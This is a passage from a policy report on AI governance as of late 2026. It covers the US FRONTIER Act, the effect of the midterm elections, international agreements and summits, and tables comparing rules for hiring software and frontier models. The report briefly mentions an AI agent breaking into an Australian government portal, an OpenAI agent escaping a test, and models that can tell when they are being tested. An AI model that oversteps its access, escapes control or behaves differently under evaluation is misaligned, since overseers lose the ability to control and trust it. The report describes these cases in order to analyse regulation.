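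The yearly auditor would check whether a company follows its own framework, as in Illinois. The licensed verifier would judge at least every six months whether the framework is good enough, which is harder. Risk counts as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. For example, a hypothetical model with $100 billion in benefits and a 2% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster would pass, because the expected loss is $20 billion. If the chance were 20%, the expected loss would be $200 billion and the model would fail. AI researchers disagree about such probabilities by far more than a factor of ten, so two honest verifiers could easily reach opposite conclusions. The test also doesn't account for who gets the benefits and who bears the risk.

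A company would have 14 days to explain what it was doing about the verifier's recommendations. The bill does not require the company to adopt them, though later regulations could. Verifiers would be immune from almost all lawsuits over disasters caused by models they had assessed. This immunity might be necessary to get anyone to take the job, but it removes one reason to be strict. The main remaining reason would be the risk of losing their licence.

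The bill would require developers to report a serious incident to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, and to law enforcement within 24 hours if lives were in danger. Loss of control over a model would count even if nobody was hurt, as would unauthorised access to its weights, so the Hugging Face break-in would probably qualify. The 72 hours would start when the developer has good reason to believe an incident has occurred, so a company that discovers a breach late could lawfully report it late. The bill would not require the company to tell the victim, so Australia would have had to rely on the US government to pass on the news.

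The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, including one that a company used only internally. A provisional order could take effect at once and last up to 45 days. The developer would have ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have to decide within another 30 days. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed. Until the final order, courts could hear only constitutional objections, so a developer might have to keep a harmless model offline for six weeks before a judge considered the evidence. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and deliberate violations could carry up to ten years in prison.

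The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That would make it harder for officials to apply the kind of pressure that critics call de facto licensing, at least when they cite that risk. The bill does not require approval before release.

The bill would preempt state laws that impose duties on developers concerning disclosure, audits or incident reports for catastrophic risk. Such duties make up most of the three state frontier laws. The June draft would have overridden state laws for three years, but the bill sets no end date. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and enforce general laws, and their attorneys general could enforce most of the federal duties. Whistleblower rules like California's would probably survive, because the bill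 does not list them among the subjects it preempts.

### What the November elections changed

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November and take control in January. AI probably did not decide many races. Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, cites exit polls in which voters called AI and data centres a major factor in their choice. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks AI swung only some local races and ballot measures, such as those on data centres. Both may be right, since people can call an issue important without it changing their vote.

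The morning after the vote, Hashim thought Democrats might hold 56 Senate seats and 261 in the House. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would need four Republicans. The AI industry's main campaign group had also lost the only competitive race it entered, in South Carolina, while groups that favour safety rules did well. This gives members of Congress less reason to fear the industry's money. Hashim expects Congress to pass something stronger than the FRONTIER Act within months, requiring the most powerful models to be tested and approved.

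Revell (2026) points out in *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* that Trump can veto AI legislation. With those gains, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives to override a veto. Hashim argues that the midterm defeat and companies' weaker resistance to regulation might persuade Trump to sign. That is possible, but in September Trump was still telling companies to police themselves.

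The sponsors must also reintroduce their bill, because unfinished bills expire with the old Congress. Preemption may then be the hardest part to negotiate. A single national standard is a large part of what companies and many Republicans would gain from a federal law, but Democrats now have less reason to give up the state laws. Even a deal would leave most state rules on hiring, lending and chatbots in place. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, likewise thinks a federal standard is possible but expects the patchwork of state laws to remain.

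On 1 December Trahan announced changes that would make her bill much stricter. Evaluators would work inside the largest laboratories, and developers would have to report near misses. The government could also order specific corrections, or pause a model, if a developer failed to adequately reduce a catastrophic risk. This last power would close the gap that lets a company reject a verifier's advice.

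### Questions from Brussels, a lawsuit and the polls

The European Commission already has compulsory powers of this kind. Since August it has sent formal requests for information to providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Each request must explain its purpose and set a deadline, and the Commission can fine a company that gives false answers or doesn't respond. The equivalent discussions in the United States take place under a framework that is not public.

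On 12 November, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to halt development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They rely on California's law against unfair business practices and quote company leaders' own warnings. Anthropic also warned investors in its leaked share prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", Basu reports. But private plaintiffs under that California law generally have to show that they have lost money or property, which is difficult when the main harm has not happened. A judge may also hesitate to stop a whole industry when legislators have chosen not to.

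Polls show wide public support for caution. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast, and 8% said too slowly. In a September poll by Quinnipiac University, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. People can be "somewhat concerned" about an outcome they think is very unlikely, so this does not mean that 73% expect a catastrophe. Neither question mentions a downside of caution, such as waiting longer for a medical tool, so the answers do not show how many people would support a particular law.

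### The case against stricter testing

The most practical objection is delay. At the five-month doubling rate that Britain's AI Security Institute measured, the length of cyber tasks that frontier models can complete grows by 15% in 30 days and by 52% in 90 (2^(1/5) ≈ 1.15 and 2^(3/5) ≈ 1.52). A hospital that had to wait three months for a new model would meanwhile be defending itself with a noticeably weaker one. This is a good argument against making everyone wait through a long review, but a weaker one against the June order, which gives selected defenders the model before the public. Attackers have to wait as well, unless they can get a similar model elsewhere.

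If the NSA published its test questions, developers could train models to do well or badly on them, and criminals could use detailed results to choose a model. The Congressional Research Service adds that a government store of sensitive model details would itself attract attackers. These risks are reasons to keep the questions and some results secret, though secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the test is any good. The risks do not explain why the framework's rules on who qualifies and how long a review takes should also be secret.

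Opponents of regulation also say that any restriction helps China. Trahan calls this argument "debunked" because California's frontier law has applied since January and many of the leading AI companies are still based there. Her evidence is weak, since California's duties are light and less than a year is too short to see much effect on where companies invest. But the opponents' claim is also weak, since a company can train its next model while the current one is under review. China also requires developers to test public chatbots before launch, although those tests mainly cover content. An order to suspend development, which the FRONTIER Act would allow in an emergency, could reduce an American company's lead much more than a 30-day review does.

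## 2019 to 2026: international principles, treaties and summits

An AI agent from an American company broke into an Australian government portal in June 2026. Outside EU law, no international agreement in force requires developers to test their models or to tell a foreign victim about such a break-in. Governments have agreed on many other things, but mostly in soft law, which is not legally binding. The table lists these commitments from weakest to strongest.

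| Agreement | Who joined | What it asks for | If someone ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD principles, 2019 | 47 adherents, including the EU | Policies that follow ten general principles | No penalty |
| UNESCO recommendation, 2021 | 193 states | Ethical rules and impact assessments | No penalty |
| G7 Hiroshima code, 2023 | Seven governments wrote it, about 20 companies reported at first | Eleven actions by developers | Bad publicity |
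| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 20 companies | A published safety framework | Bad publicity |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | 20 states and the EU signed, only the EU ratified | National measures to protect human rights | Nothing yet, because it is not in force |

### Principles and a definition that spread

The OECD adopted its AI principles in May 2019. Five are for organisations that build or use AI, covering matters such as fairness, transparency and accountability, and five are for governments. A month later the G20, which includes China and Russia, endorsed principles drawn from them. In May 2024, after chatbots had spread, the OECD revised the text. It added concerns about false information and the environment, and called for ways to override, repair or safely retire a system that risks causing undue harm.

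The OECD's definition of an AI system has probably had more effect than its principles. The 2019 version described a machine that pursues "human-defined objectives" by making predictions, recommendations or decisions. The US Congress copied it into a statute in 2020. The definition fitted language models badly, because they write text and can learn objectives that nobody defined. In November 2023 the OECD therefore added "content" to the list of outputs and allowed for "implicit" objectives.

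EU legislators were finishing the AI Act at the time. The Commission's 2021 proposal had defined AI by a list of programming techniques, and the final Act replaced the list with wording close to the OECD's. Colorado and California then used similar wording in their own laws. Adopting this definition was voluntary, but it spared legislators from arguing over their own, and companies preferred one test to several. Software that counts as AI in the EU will therefore usually count in California too, though its maker's duties may be completely different in each. Japan's law, however, describes AI as technology that substitutes for human cognition, reasoning and judgement.

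UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted its recommendation on the ethics of AI in November 2021. The recommendation is more specific than the OECD's principles and rejects the use of AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. China accepted the text but still runs one of the world's largest camera surveillance systems. The United States was not a UNESCO member in 2021, rejoined in 2023 and has said it will leave again at the end of 2026. UNESCO has also helped dozens of governments list the gaps in their laws, data and skills, which is probably its most useful work for a ministry with no AI specialists.

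### Company promises

The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, published a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023, after talks that began under Japan's presidency in Hiroshima. Its eleven actions include testing models, protecting them from theft and publishing the models' limits. Nobody collected evidence on whether companies did any of this until February 2025, when the OECD opened a reporting scheme. About 20 organisations answered in the first round. The scheme's standard questionnaire makes companies easier to compare, although nobody checks their answers.

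At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, and four more joined later. They included the main American developers, Zhipu AI from China and G42 from the United Arab Emirates. Each company promised to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. This goes further than California's SB 53, which does not require a company to withhold any model. But each company chooses its own thresholds, and only about 12 of the 20 had published a framework by March 2025. Even so, the EU's Code of Practice and three American state laws now call for such frameworks.

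### The Council of Europe's treaty

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, began work on an AI treaty in 2019 and opened it for signature on 5 September 2024. Countries outside Europe can join. The treaty (Council of Europe, 2024) requires each party to ensure that public authorities, and companies acting for them, use AI consistently with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Where AI significantly affects human rights, people must be able to complain to an authority and get enough information to contest a decision. Dutch parents who asked why the tax authority had stopped their childcare payments often got no answer. Governments must also assess risks and consider whether to ban some uses.

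The treaty has no list of banned practices or high-risk systems. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, argues that this makes it more abstract than the AI Act but not necessarily weaker, and that its principles could guide how human rights law develops. That could matter because the European Court of Human Rights often draws on other Council of Europe treaties.

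She is more critical of how the treaty deals with private companies. After comparing the published drafts, she concludes that the negotiators reduced protection, in part by regulating companies only indirectly. A government must address the risks that private firms create, either by applying the treaty's principles to those firms or by taking "other appropriate measures". Norway chose to apply the principles, Ukraine chose other measures, and the EU declared that it will rely on the AI Act. The protection for a job applicant rejected by a private employer's software would therefore depend on the country.

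The Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI does not cover national defence or most research on unreleased systems, and parties need not apply it to national security. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls the security exception a "blanket exemption" and warns that an unclear scope makes the law less predictable, which is a serious fault when private companies do so much AI development.

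By late October 2026, 20 states and the EU had signed the Council of Europe's AI treaty, according to Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database. The states include the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan and Israel. Only the EU has ratified it, at a ministers' meeting in Chișinău on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, and the EU is not a member state. It takes effect about three months after the fifth requirement is met, so it cannot be in force before 2027.

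So far the treaty has changed little, because the only signatory to ratify it already had a more detailed law. The United States could ratify it only with the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. Even in force, the treaty would have no court or fines of its own. Parties would report within two years, and periodically after that, to a conference of all the parties, which could make recommendations.

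### From safety to investment

The British government held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration saying that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic" harm. They also backed a scientific report on the risks, chaired by Yoshua Bengio. Britain and the United States announced government institutes to test models, and the Seoul summit six months later led to a network of such institutes. China attended in Seoul but did not sign the ministers' statement.

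The Paris summit of February 2025, which France chaired with India, shifted the focus to investment. President Emmanuel Macron used it to announce €109 billion of investment in French AI, and the European Commission announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion across the EU. About 60 governments and organisations, including China, endorsed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI that contained little about catastrophic risk.

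The United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's statement. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry, and that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Some critics suspected that Britain wanted to please Washington, which British officials denied.

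New Delhi hosted the next summit in February 2026, the first in a developing country. It focused on access to computing power, local languages and skills, and companies announced large investments in Indian data centres. More than 80 countries and organisations endorsed the final declaration, this time including the United States and Britain. The declaration was not binding, and the head of the American delegation said at the summit that his government rejected global governance of AI.

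Part of the shift came from the hosts' interests. France wanted investment and had a promising AI developer to protect. India and many poorer countries could not afford to build the kind of model that might go rogue, and they had reason to worry more about being left out of AI. Britain's agenda lost its main government supporter when the US presidency changed hands. Safety also seemed less urgent because no disaster had followed the warnings of 2023. The names changed too, with Britain's AI Safety Institute becoming the AI Security Institute and the network becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

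### Shared evidence and the United Nations

The second *International AI Safety Report*, which continued the scientific work begun at Bletchley, appeared in February 2026. More than 100 experts led by Bengio wrote it, and some 30 countries backed it, though the United States withheld its support. The report found that tests before release often fail to predict how a model will behave in use, partly because some models can tell when they are being tested. It also described an "evidence dilemma" about when governments should act, which is similar to Collingridge's dilemma. Parts of the report were soon out of date because Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview two months later.

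The UN General Assembly set up two bodies on AI through a resolution in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve as individuals and publish a yearly report that must not prescribe policy. The General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of all member states. Geneva is the first host, in 2026, and New York is due to follow in 2027. Both bodies deal only with civilian AI, and neither can make binding decisions.

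According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council on 24 November that the dialogue gives every country a voice and the panel gives them all the same evidence. Many countries had no voice before; in 2024, a UN advisory group reviewed seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN and found that 118 countries had joined none of them.

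China has taken up this complaint. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 and its action plan of July 2025 call for a central role for the UN, an equal right for all countries to develop AI and more help for poorer ones. Chinese officials also object to countries that block others' access to technology, plainly referring to American limits on exports of advanced chips. Also in July 2025, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai, and its legislature has since ratified the founding agreement. An organisation that spreads Chinese models and standards would serve China's interests, but it might also benefit countries that cannot afford American systems. The proposals support risk assessment and testing only in general terms, which would not stop any developer from releasing a model.

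### Autonomous weapons

Most AI laws exempt military use, so the main talks on weapons take place separately. Since 2014, states have met in Geneva under a UN convention on conventional weapons to discuss arms that select and attack targets without further human action, such as a drone that keeps hunting for tanks after losing contact with its operator. Many governments want to ban any of these weapons that people cannot effectively control, and to restrict where and for how long the rest may operate. The United States and Russia argue that the existing laws of war are enough. In December 2024, 166 states voted for a General Assembly resolution on the subject and three, including Russia, voted against. However, the Geneva talks need consensus, so one government can block a treaty. Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by 2026, but in his speech on 24 November he was still asking states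 to start negotiating one.

### November 2026

The security incidents of 2026 made safety a top priority again. In September, Canada and 19 other countries issued a joint statement at the UN supporting closer supervision of AI, while the American government opposed regulation, according to The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026).

Macron then hosted a meeting on 9 November that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies as the first signatories, with the text still open to others. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, lists nine governments. The three additions are Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain, which had refused to sign in Paris the year before. The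 companies include Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI.

The signatories promise to work towards a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and share warnings of serious incidents. Developers also promise to have ways to shut down models "within their control, including during training and internal use". This promise would cover a test like the one from which OpenAI's agent escaped, but not copies of a model that other people have downloaded. Developers' promise to support outside evaluation is looser, since it applies only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The signatories also agree only to explore whether a permanent mechanism for cooperation would help. The French version, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), includes verification among the urgent tasks, but the copy on the Canadian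 prime minister's website omits the word.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacks teeth. She points out that it sets no shared limits on risk and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the American Treasury secretary took part in the discussions. Six weeks earlier, Google and Meta had signed Trump's accord, which is no more binding. The Paris Call's promise of strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise may have put them off.

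Two weeks later, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. They could begin by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to AFP's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he also wanted countries to share information about near misses. The Council of Europe took five years to get from its first decision to a treaty that countries could sign, so anything ready by November 2027 will almost certainly be soft law.

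Canada wants a permanent body called a Technology Stability Board. Evan Solomon, its minister for AI, was already discussing a safety organisation with other G7 countries in September (The Canadian Press, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, 2026). On 3 December he said that something had to be set up very quickly (Karadeglija, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*, 2026). The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 created after the 2008 financial crisis and which Mark Carney, now Canada's prime minister, chaired from 2011 to 2018. Its members agree on standards, national regulators carry them out, and the members review one another's progress, but the board cannot give orders to banks. An AI board on the same lines could start work without a treaty, but would depend on each country having a regulator with real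 powers.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the EU has renewed its push for a global pact through the G7, the G20 and the UN, hoping that the midterm elections weakened Trump. Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026).

### The case for global rules

A country harmed by an AI system may have no authority over the company that made it. Australia, for example, could not inspect OpenAI's laboratory. Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can also run it in a country without AI rules. Uuk reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, argues that incidents like the Hugging Face break-in are often international and likely to recur.

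Governments also face the dilemma of two competing firms that would both be safer if both tested their models. A country that imposes long tests alone may lose investment, or a military advantage, to one that does not. If all leading countries impose them, none falls behind. The industry is divided. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead.

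Both arguments are about cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. They are much weaker for a hiring tool in Seoul that rejects local applicants, because South Korea can regulate that tool by itself. A separate argument, about trade, is that common standards might make such tools cheaper to sell abroad.

### Rivalry, verification and sovereignty

An agreement without the United States and China would leave out most frontier developers, and each suspects that the other would use a pause to catch up or pull ahead. Supporters of a deal reply that rivals can cooperate when they fear the same outcome, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they limited nuclear weapons. Presidents Biden and Xi cooperated on AI in a small way in November 2024, when they agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. But neither side gave up anything it wanted, so the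 agreement is weak evidence that they would accept limits on training.

Any international limits on AI models would need verification. Models are harder to inspect than missiles because a model is a file that fits on a few disks. Training one is harder to hide because it takes many chips and a lot of electrical power. A cluster large enough to fall under the reporting rule in Biden's 2023 order could perform 10^26 operations in about a month, so a secret site with a tenth of the power would take about ten months. Newer chips shorten that time and better training methods reduce the computation needed, so a limit based on power would have to tighten every few years. Inspectors would also have to distinguish training from ordinary use, and they could not learn how a model behaves by counting chips.

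Even the EU has trouble verifying AI companies' claims within its own borders. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, three civil society groups and researchers including Stuart Russell say that the most demanding duties in European law rest on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check claims about compute and test results. They also want it to support Canada's board. If the EU cannot yet verify claims from companies that are legally required to cooperate, a global body without the power to require cooperation would do worse.

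Many governments also object to outsiders deciding what they may build. The United States wants to preserve its freedom of action. Poorer countries worry that those leading in AI will write rules that protect their lead, and Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said at the November summit that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. One answer is to apply strict rules only to the few companies that train frontier models, and to offer other countries something in return. Participants in Barbados proposed shared regional pools of chips to give each country a basic level of computing power.

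Another answer is to do without universal agreement. Guterres compared AI with aviation, where countries share minimum safety standards, certify their own airlines and can ban airlines from countries with poor oversight. A group of large markets could likewise refuse models that had not passed an agreed test. A chatbot is harder to keep out than an aeroplane, and Italians used virtual private networks to get around the block on ChatGPT in 2023. But companies need paying customers, and a bank or hospital is unlikely to buy a banned model through a virtual private network.

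A mistake in a global rule is also very hard to correct. Stoyanova notes that the Council of Europe's advisers preferred a treaty of broad principles partly because they thought detailed duties might be premature and could obstruct innovation. Negotiators could put the principles in a treaty and leave compute thresholds and test methods to a technical body that can revise them every year. But governments would then be agreeing to thresholds and methods they had not seen, which the current American administration is very unlikely to accept.

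## The approaches compared on the same two systems

A government can be strict about one AI product and lenient about another, so a general description of its approach is a poor guide to what a particular company must do. The tables therefore compare the rules for two hypothetical products, a program that ranks job applicants and a new frontier model. They give the law as of early December 2026, with "not yet" before anything that has not taken effect.

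### Ranking job applicants in six cities

Suppose an employer with $2 billion in yearly revenue buys software that scores CVs. Recruiters interview the top tenth of applicants, and nobody reads the other applications. The last column gives the highest fine under the rules in that row, though discrimination suits could cost more.

| City | Before use | Who checks | After a serious failure | Largest fine |
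|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | Assess privacy risks, inform applicants and the works council. Not yet (December 2027): vendor controls risks, checks its data for bias and registers the tool | Employer; privacy regulator can inspect. Not yet: vendor assesses its own tool | Human review, lawsuit, regulator's order. Not yet: vendor reports and corrects the fault | $80 million (4% of turnover) |
| Denver | Not yet (January 2027): post a notice | Not yet: attorney general | Discrimination suit. Not yet: explanation, correction of data, human review | Not yet: $20,000 per violation |
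| New York City | Yearly independent bias audit, published summary, notice to applicants | An auditor whom the employer pays; city department | Discrimination suit | $1,500 per violation per day |
| London | Assess privacy risks, inform applicants | Employer; privacy regulator can inspect | Human review, tribunal claim, regulator's order | $80 million (4% of turnover) |
| Seoul | Vendor works out whether the tool is "high-impact" and, if so, manages risks and arranges human oversight | Vendor; ministry can investigate | Order to correct or suspend the tool | About $20,000. Not yet: the grace period lasts until at least January 2027 |
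| Shanghai | Assess privacy risks, inform applicants | Employer; internet regulator can inspect | Applicant can refuse the decision or sue; regulator's order | $100 million (5% of turnover) |

The three largest fines come from privacy laws. The GDPR makes employers assess the risks before they profile people in this way, and France's Labour Code makes them tell applicants and the works council about their recruitment methods. China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 requires a similar assessment before a company automates decisions about people. When the AI Act's rules on hiring tools take effect in December 2027, the maximum fine for breaking them will be 3% of turnover, less than the GDPR already allows.

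Those rules may never apply to this program. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that they exempt systems already on the market unless someone substantially modifies them. A Parisian applicant in 2028 could therefore be protected by the new rules at one company and only by the GDPR at another, depending on when each vendor launched its product.

In Denver almost nothing takes effect until 1 January, and xAI's lawsuit could delay it further. The law has no exemption for small organisations and also covers non-profits (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). The state can count each affected person as a separate violation, so failing to give 100 rejected applicants an explanation could in theory cost $2 million. Enforcement will probably be much gentler in the first year. According to Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology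 Act*, the attorney general has said he will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. Crenshaw, who writes for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, objects that this promise is not binding. Applicants could object too, since nobody has defined "egregious".

New York City is the only one of the six where someone outside the company must measure whether the tool selects some groups less often than others. The European vendor will have to check its own data for bias. Elsewhere the law mostly helps one applicant at a time, which does little about a pattern visible only across thousands of applications. New York's fine is small, though. An employer that used an unaudited tool every day for a year would owe at most about $550,000 (365 × $1,500), and the city has hardly enforced the law.

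South Korea's rules have a different gap. They require the vendor to tell the employer that the product uses AI, which the employer presumably already knew, but they don't require the vendor to tell the applicant.

The results change if a recruiter reads every application and treats the ranking as one factor among several. New York would no longer require an audit, because the ranking no longer outweighs everything else. Applicants in London and Shanghai would lose the right to contest or refuse the decision, because it is no longer fully automated. In Paris that right would depend on how strongly the recruiter relies on the score, and in Seoul the tool may no longer count as high-impact. Only the EU's postponed rules and Colorado's law, which also covers software that merely assists a decision, would still apply in full.

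The software and any bias in it are the same in both versions. An employer can therefore avoid these rules by adding a recruiter who nearly always agrees with the ranking, and an outsider would struggle to tell that recruiter from a careful one.

### Releasing a frontier model in five markets

The second company also has $2 billion in revenue. It has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, which is 30 times the EU's threshold for systemic risk and three times the threshold in the American state laws. It wants to offer the model to the public as a chatbot.

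| Market | Before release | Who checks | After a serious failure | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks, protect the weights, publish a summary of the training data | Developer; usually outside evaluators if it signed the Code of Practice; AI Office can examine the model | Report the incident; Commission can order changes or withdraw the model | $60 million (3% of turnover) |
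| United States | California: publish a safety framework and a report on the model. Federal: voluntary government access. Not yet: New York (January 2027), Illinois (January 2027 and 2028) | No compulsory outside check. Not yet: yearly auditor in Illinois (2028) | Report to California within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger. Not yet: reports to New York (within 72 hours) and Illinois | $1 million per violation. Not yet: $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois |
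| China | Test the training data and the model's answers, pass a security assessment, file the service | Developer; officials can delay the filing | Stop the output and correct the model; officials can suspend the service | None in the generative AI rules, but other laws carry fines |
| Britain | Nothing compulsory | AI Security Institute, if the developer agrees | Existing regulators act if the failure breaks their laws | None specific to models |
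| Japan | General duty to cooperate with the government | Nobody | Government can investigate, give advice and inform the public | None |

The ranking of places by strictness is quite different from that in the first table. In London, the employer with a CV scanner risks a fine of 4% of its turnover, while the developer of a frontier model faces no comparable penalty unless it breaks a general law, such as privacy law. The EU has postponed its rules on hiring tools, but, as Steptoe notes, the July 2026 amendment did not defer the duties on general-purpose models.

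For this company, California's maximum fine for a single violation is one-sixtieth of Europe's. The thresholds matter as much as the fines. If the company had used 5 × 10^25 operations in training, none of the three state laws would apply, but its European duties would stay the same. If its revenue were $400 million, California would no longer require a safety framework, while in Europe only the size of the fine would change. China's procedure doesn't depend on either number, so a public chatbot trained with a thousandth of the computation would go through the same one.

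A May 2026 count by the research group Epoch AI illustrates the difference in coverage. It included three models trained with more than 10^26 operations and around fifteen trained with between 10^25 and 10^26, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. The true numbers are surely higher, because developers of the newest models rarely publish their training compute.

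China and the EU both have real power over the release of an AI system, but the dangers they check for are largely different. Chinese tests cover what a chatbot says to the public, while European evaluators must consider weapons and loss of control, so passing one evaluation is very little evidence that a system would pass the other.

The American row omits export controls, which officials have used on AI models without any AI statute. CSIS reports that on 12 June 2026 the federal government issued an export-control directive that blocked non-US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. For a company with many foreign customers, such an order could cost far more than California's fine.

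### Market, state and rights

*Digital Empires* (2023), by the Columbia University law professor Anu Bradford, is the best-known account of how the large powers differ. It describes American regulation of technology as market-driven, Chinese regulation as state-driven and European regulation as rights-driven. Under the American model, officials intervene little and trust companies to innovate. The Chinese leadership uses technology to strengthen the economy and its own political control. European governments intervene to protect individuals and democracy, and to spread the gains from technology more fairly.

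The frontier model fits this fairly well. Federal testing in Washington is voluntary, and *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes the arrangement as self-regulatory. Chinese officials want to know whether the chatbot will give acceptable answers about the political system. The EU's Code of Practice calls for developers to consider fundamental rights as well as casualties, while the American state laws measure harm by deaths, injuries and property damage.

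The hiring tool fits Bradford's labels much less well. An applicant in Shanghai has a right to refuse an automated decision, and the maximum fine for violating it is larger than in Paris. The right applies against companies but not the state, so it is consistent with Bradford's view of Chinese politics, but one would not expect it from the label "state-driven". Of the places compared, only New York City, in the "market-driven" United States, requires an outside bias audit. The "rights-driven" EU postponed its main protection for job applicants, partly because companies said it would make Europe less competitive.

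The American federal government has also moved away from its "market-driven" label in 2026. An electronic intelligence service now uses a classified test to decide which models deserve special attention, and officials have restricted who may use a company's product. Both measures look more state-driven than market-driven, although the president still tells companies to police themselves. In her book, published before any of this, Bradford argued that the American model was losing influence abroad. She can cite the state laws as evidence that it was losing support at home too.

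Britain, Japan and South Korea, which also appear in the tables, are not among her three powers and borrow from more than one model. Korea, for instance, uses risk categories like Europe's and, like Japan, is reluctant to impose fines. The typology is more useful for predicting which arguments will persuade a government than what a company has to do on a given day, which depends heavily on old privacy laws, start dates and thresholds.

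### Do EU rules spread abroad?

Bradford also named the Brussels effect, in a 2012 article. She claims that the EU can set rules for the world without asking other governments to agree. This effect is different from the AI Act's legal reach, which extends to foreign companies that sell in the EU, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out. The Brussels effect concerns what those companies do in other markets, where the Act does not apply.

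The Brussels effect depends on costs. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer would spend an extra $8 million a year to follow EU rules worldwide, or $12 million to maintain a separate European version. It will choose the less expensive option and sell the European version everywhere. If a separate version costs only $3 million, it will sell that version in Europe and leave its product unchanged elsewhere. Bradford expects the effect when the EU market is too large to give up, its regulators are capable, its rules are stricter than others, its consumers cannot easily move elsewhere, and the product is hard to split into regional versions. A company that already bears the cost may then ask its own government to impose the same rule on its domestic rivals.

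Some parts of a frontier model are very hard to vary by market. A developer cleans its training data once and is unlikely to train a second model just for Europe, but it can easily change the release date, filters and published documents for each market. Hiring software is even easier to vary because vendors already adapt it to local languages and labour laws. A vendor could therefore leave the automatic logs that the EU will require switched off in Denver.

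Some evidence for the effect has emerged since 2024. South Korea's law and Brazil's bill use the EU's idea of stricter duties for riskier systems, as did Colorado's first law. Most of the relevant developers, including American ones, signed the EU's Code of Practice. CSIS cites a 2025 University of Oxford study that found companies' own safety frameworks closely matched the Code.

Other evidence suggests the EU has had less influence. Colorado repealed its law before it applied, Canada's bill lapsed, Korea left out most of the penalties, and Britain and Japan chose different approaches. The Centre for the Governance of AI also found that developers have delayed or withheld some releases in the EU. Under Bradford's theory, a company should split its product between markets only when splitting is cheap, and releasing later in Europe is a way of splitting it by date. The direction of influence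 in the Oxford finding is also uncertain, since the Code's drafters may have copied the companies more than the reverse. In 2024, the year before the Code appeared, twenty companies had promised safety frameworks in Seoul and California's legislature had passed a bill that required safety protocols.

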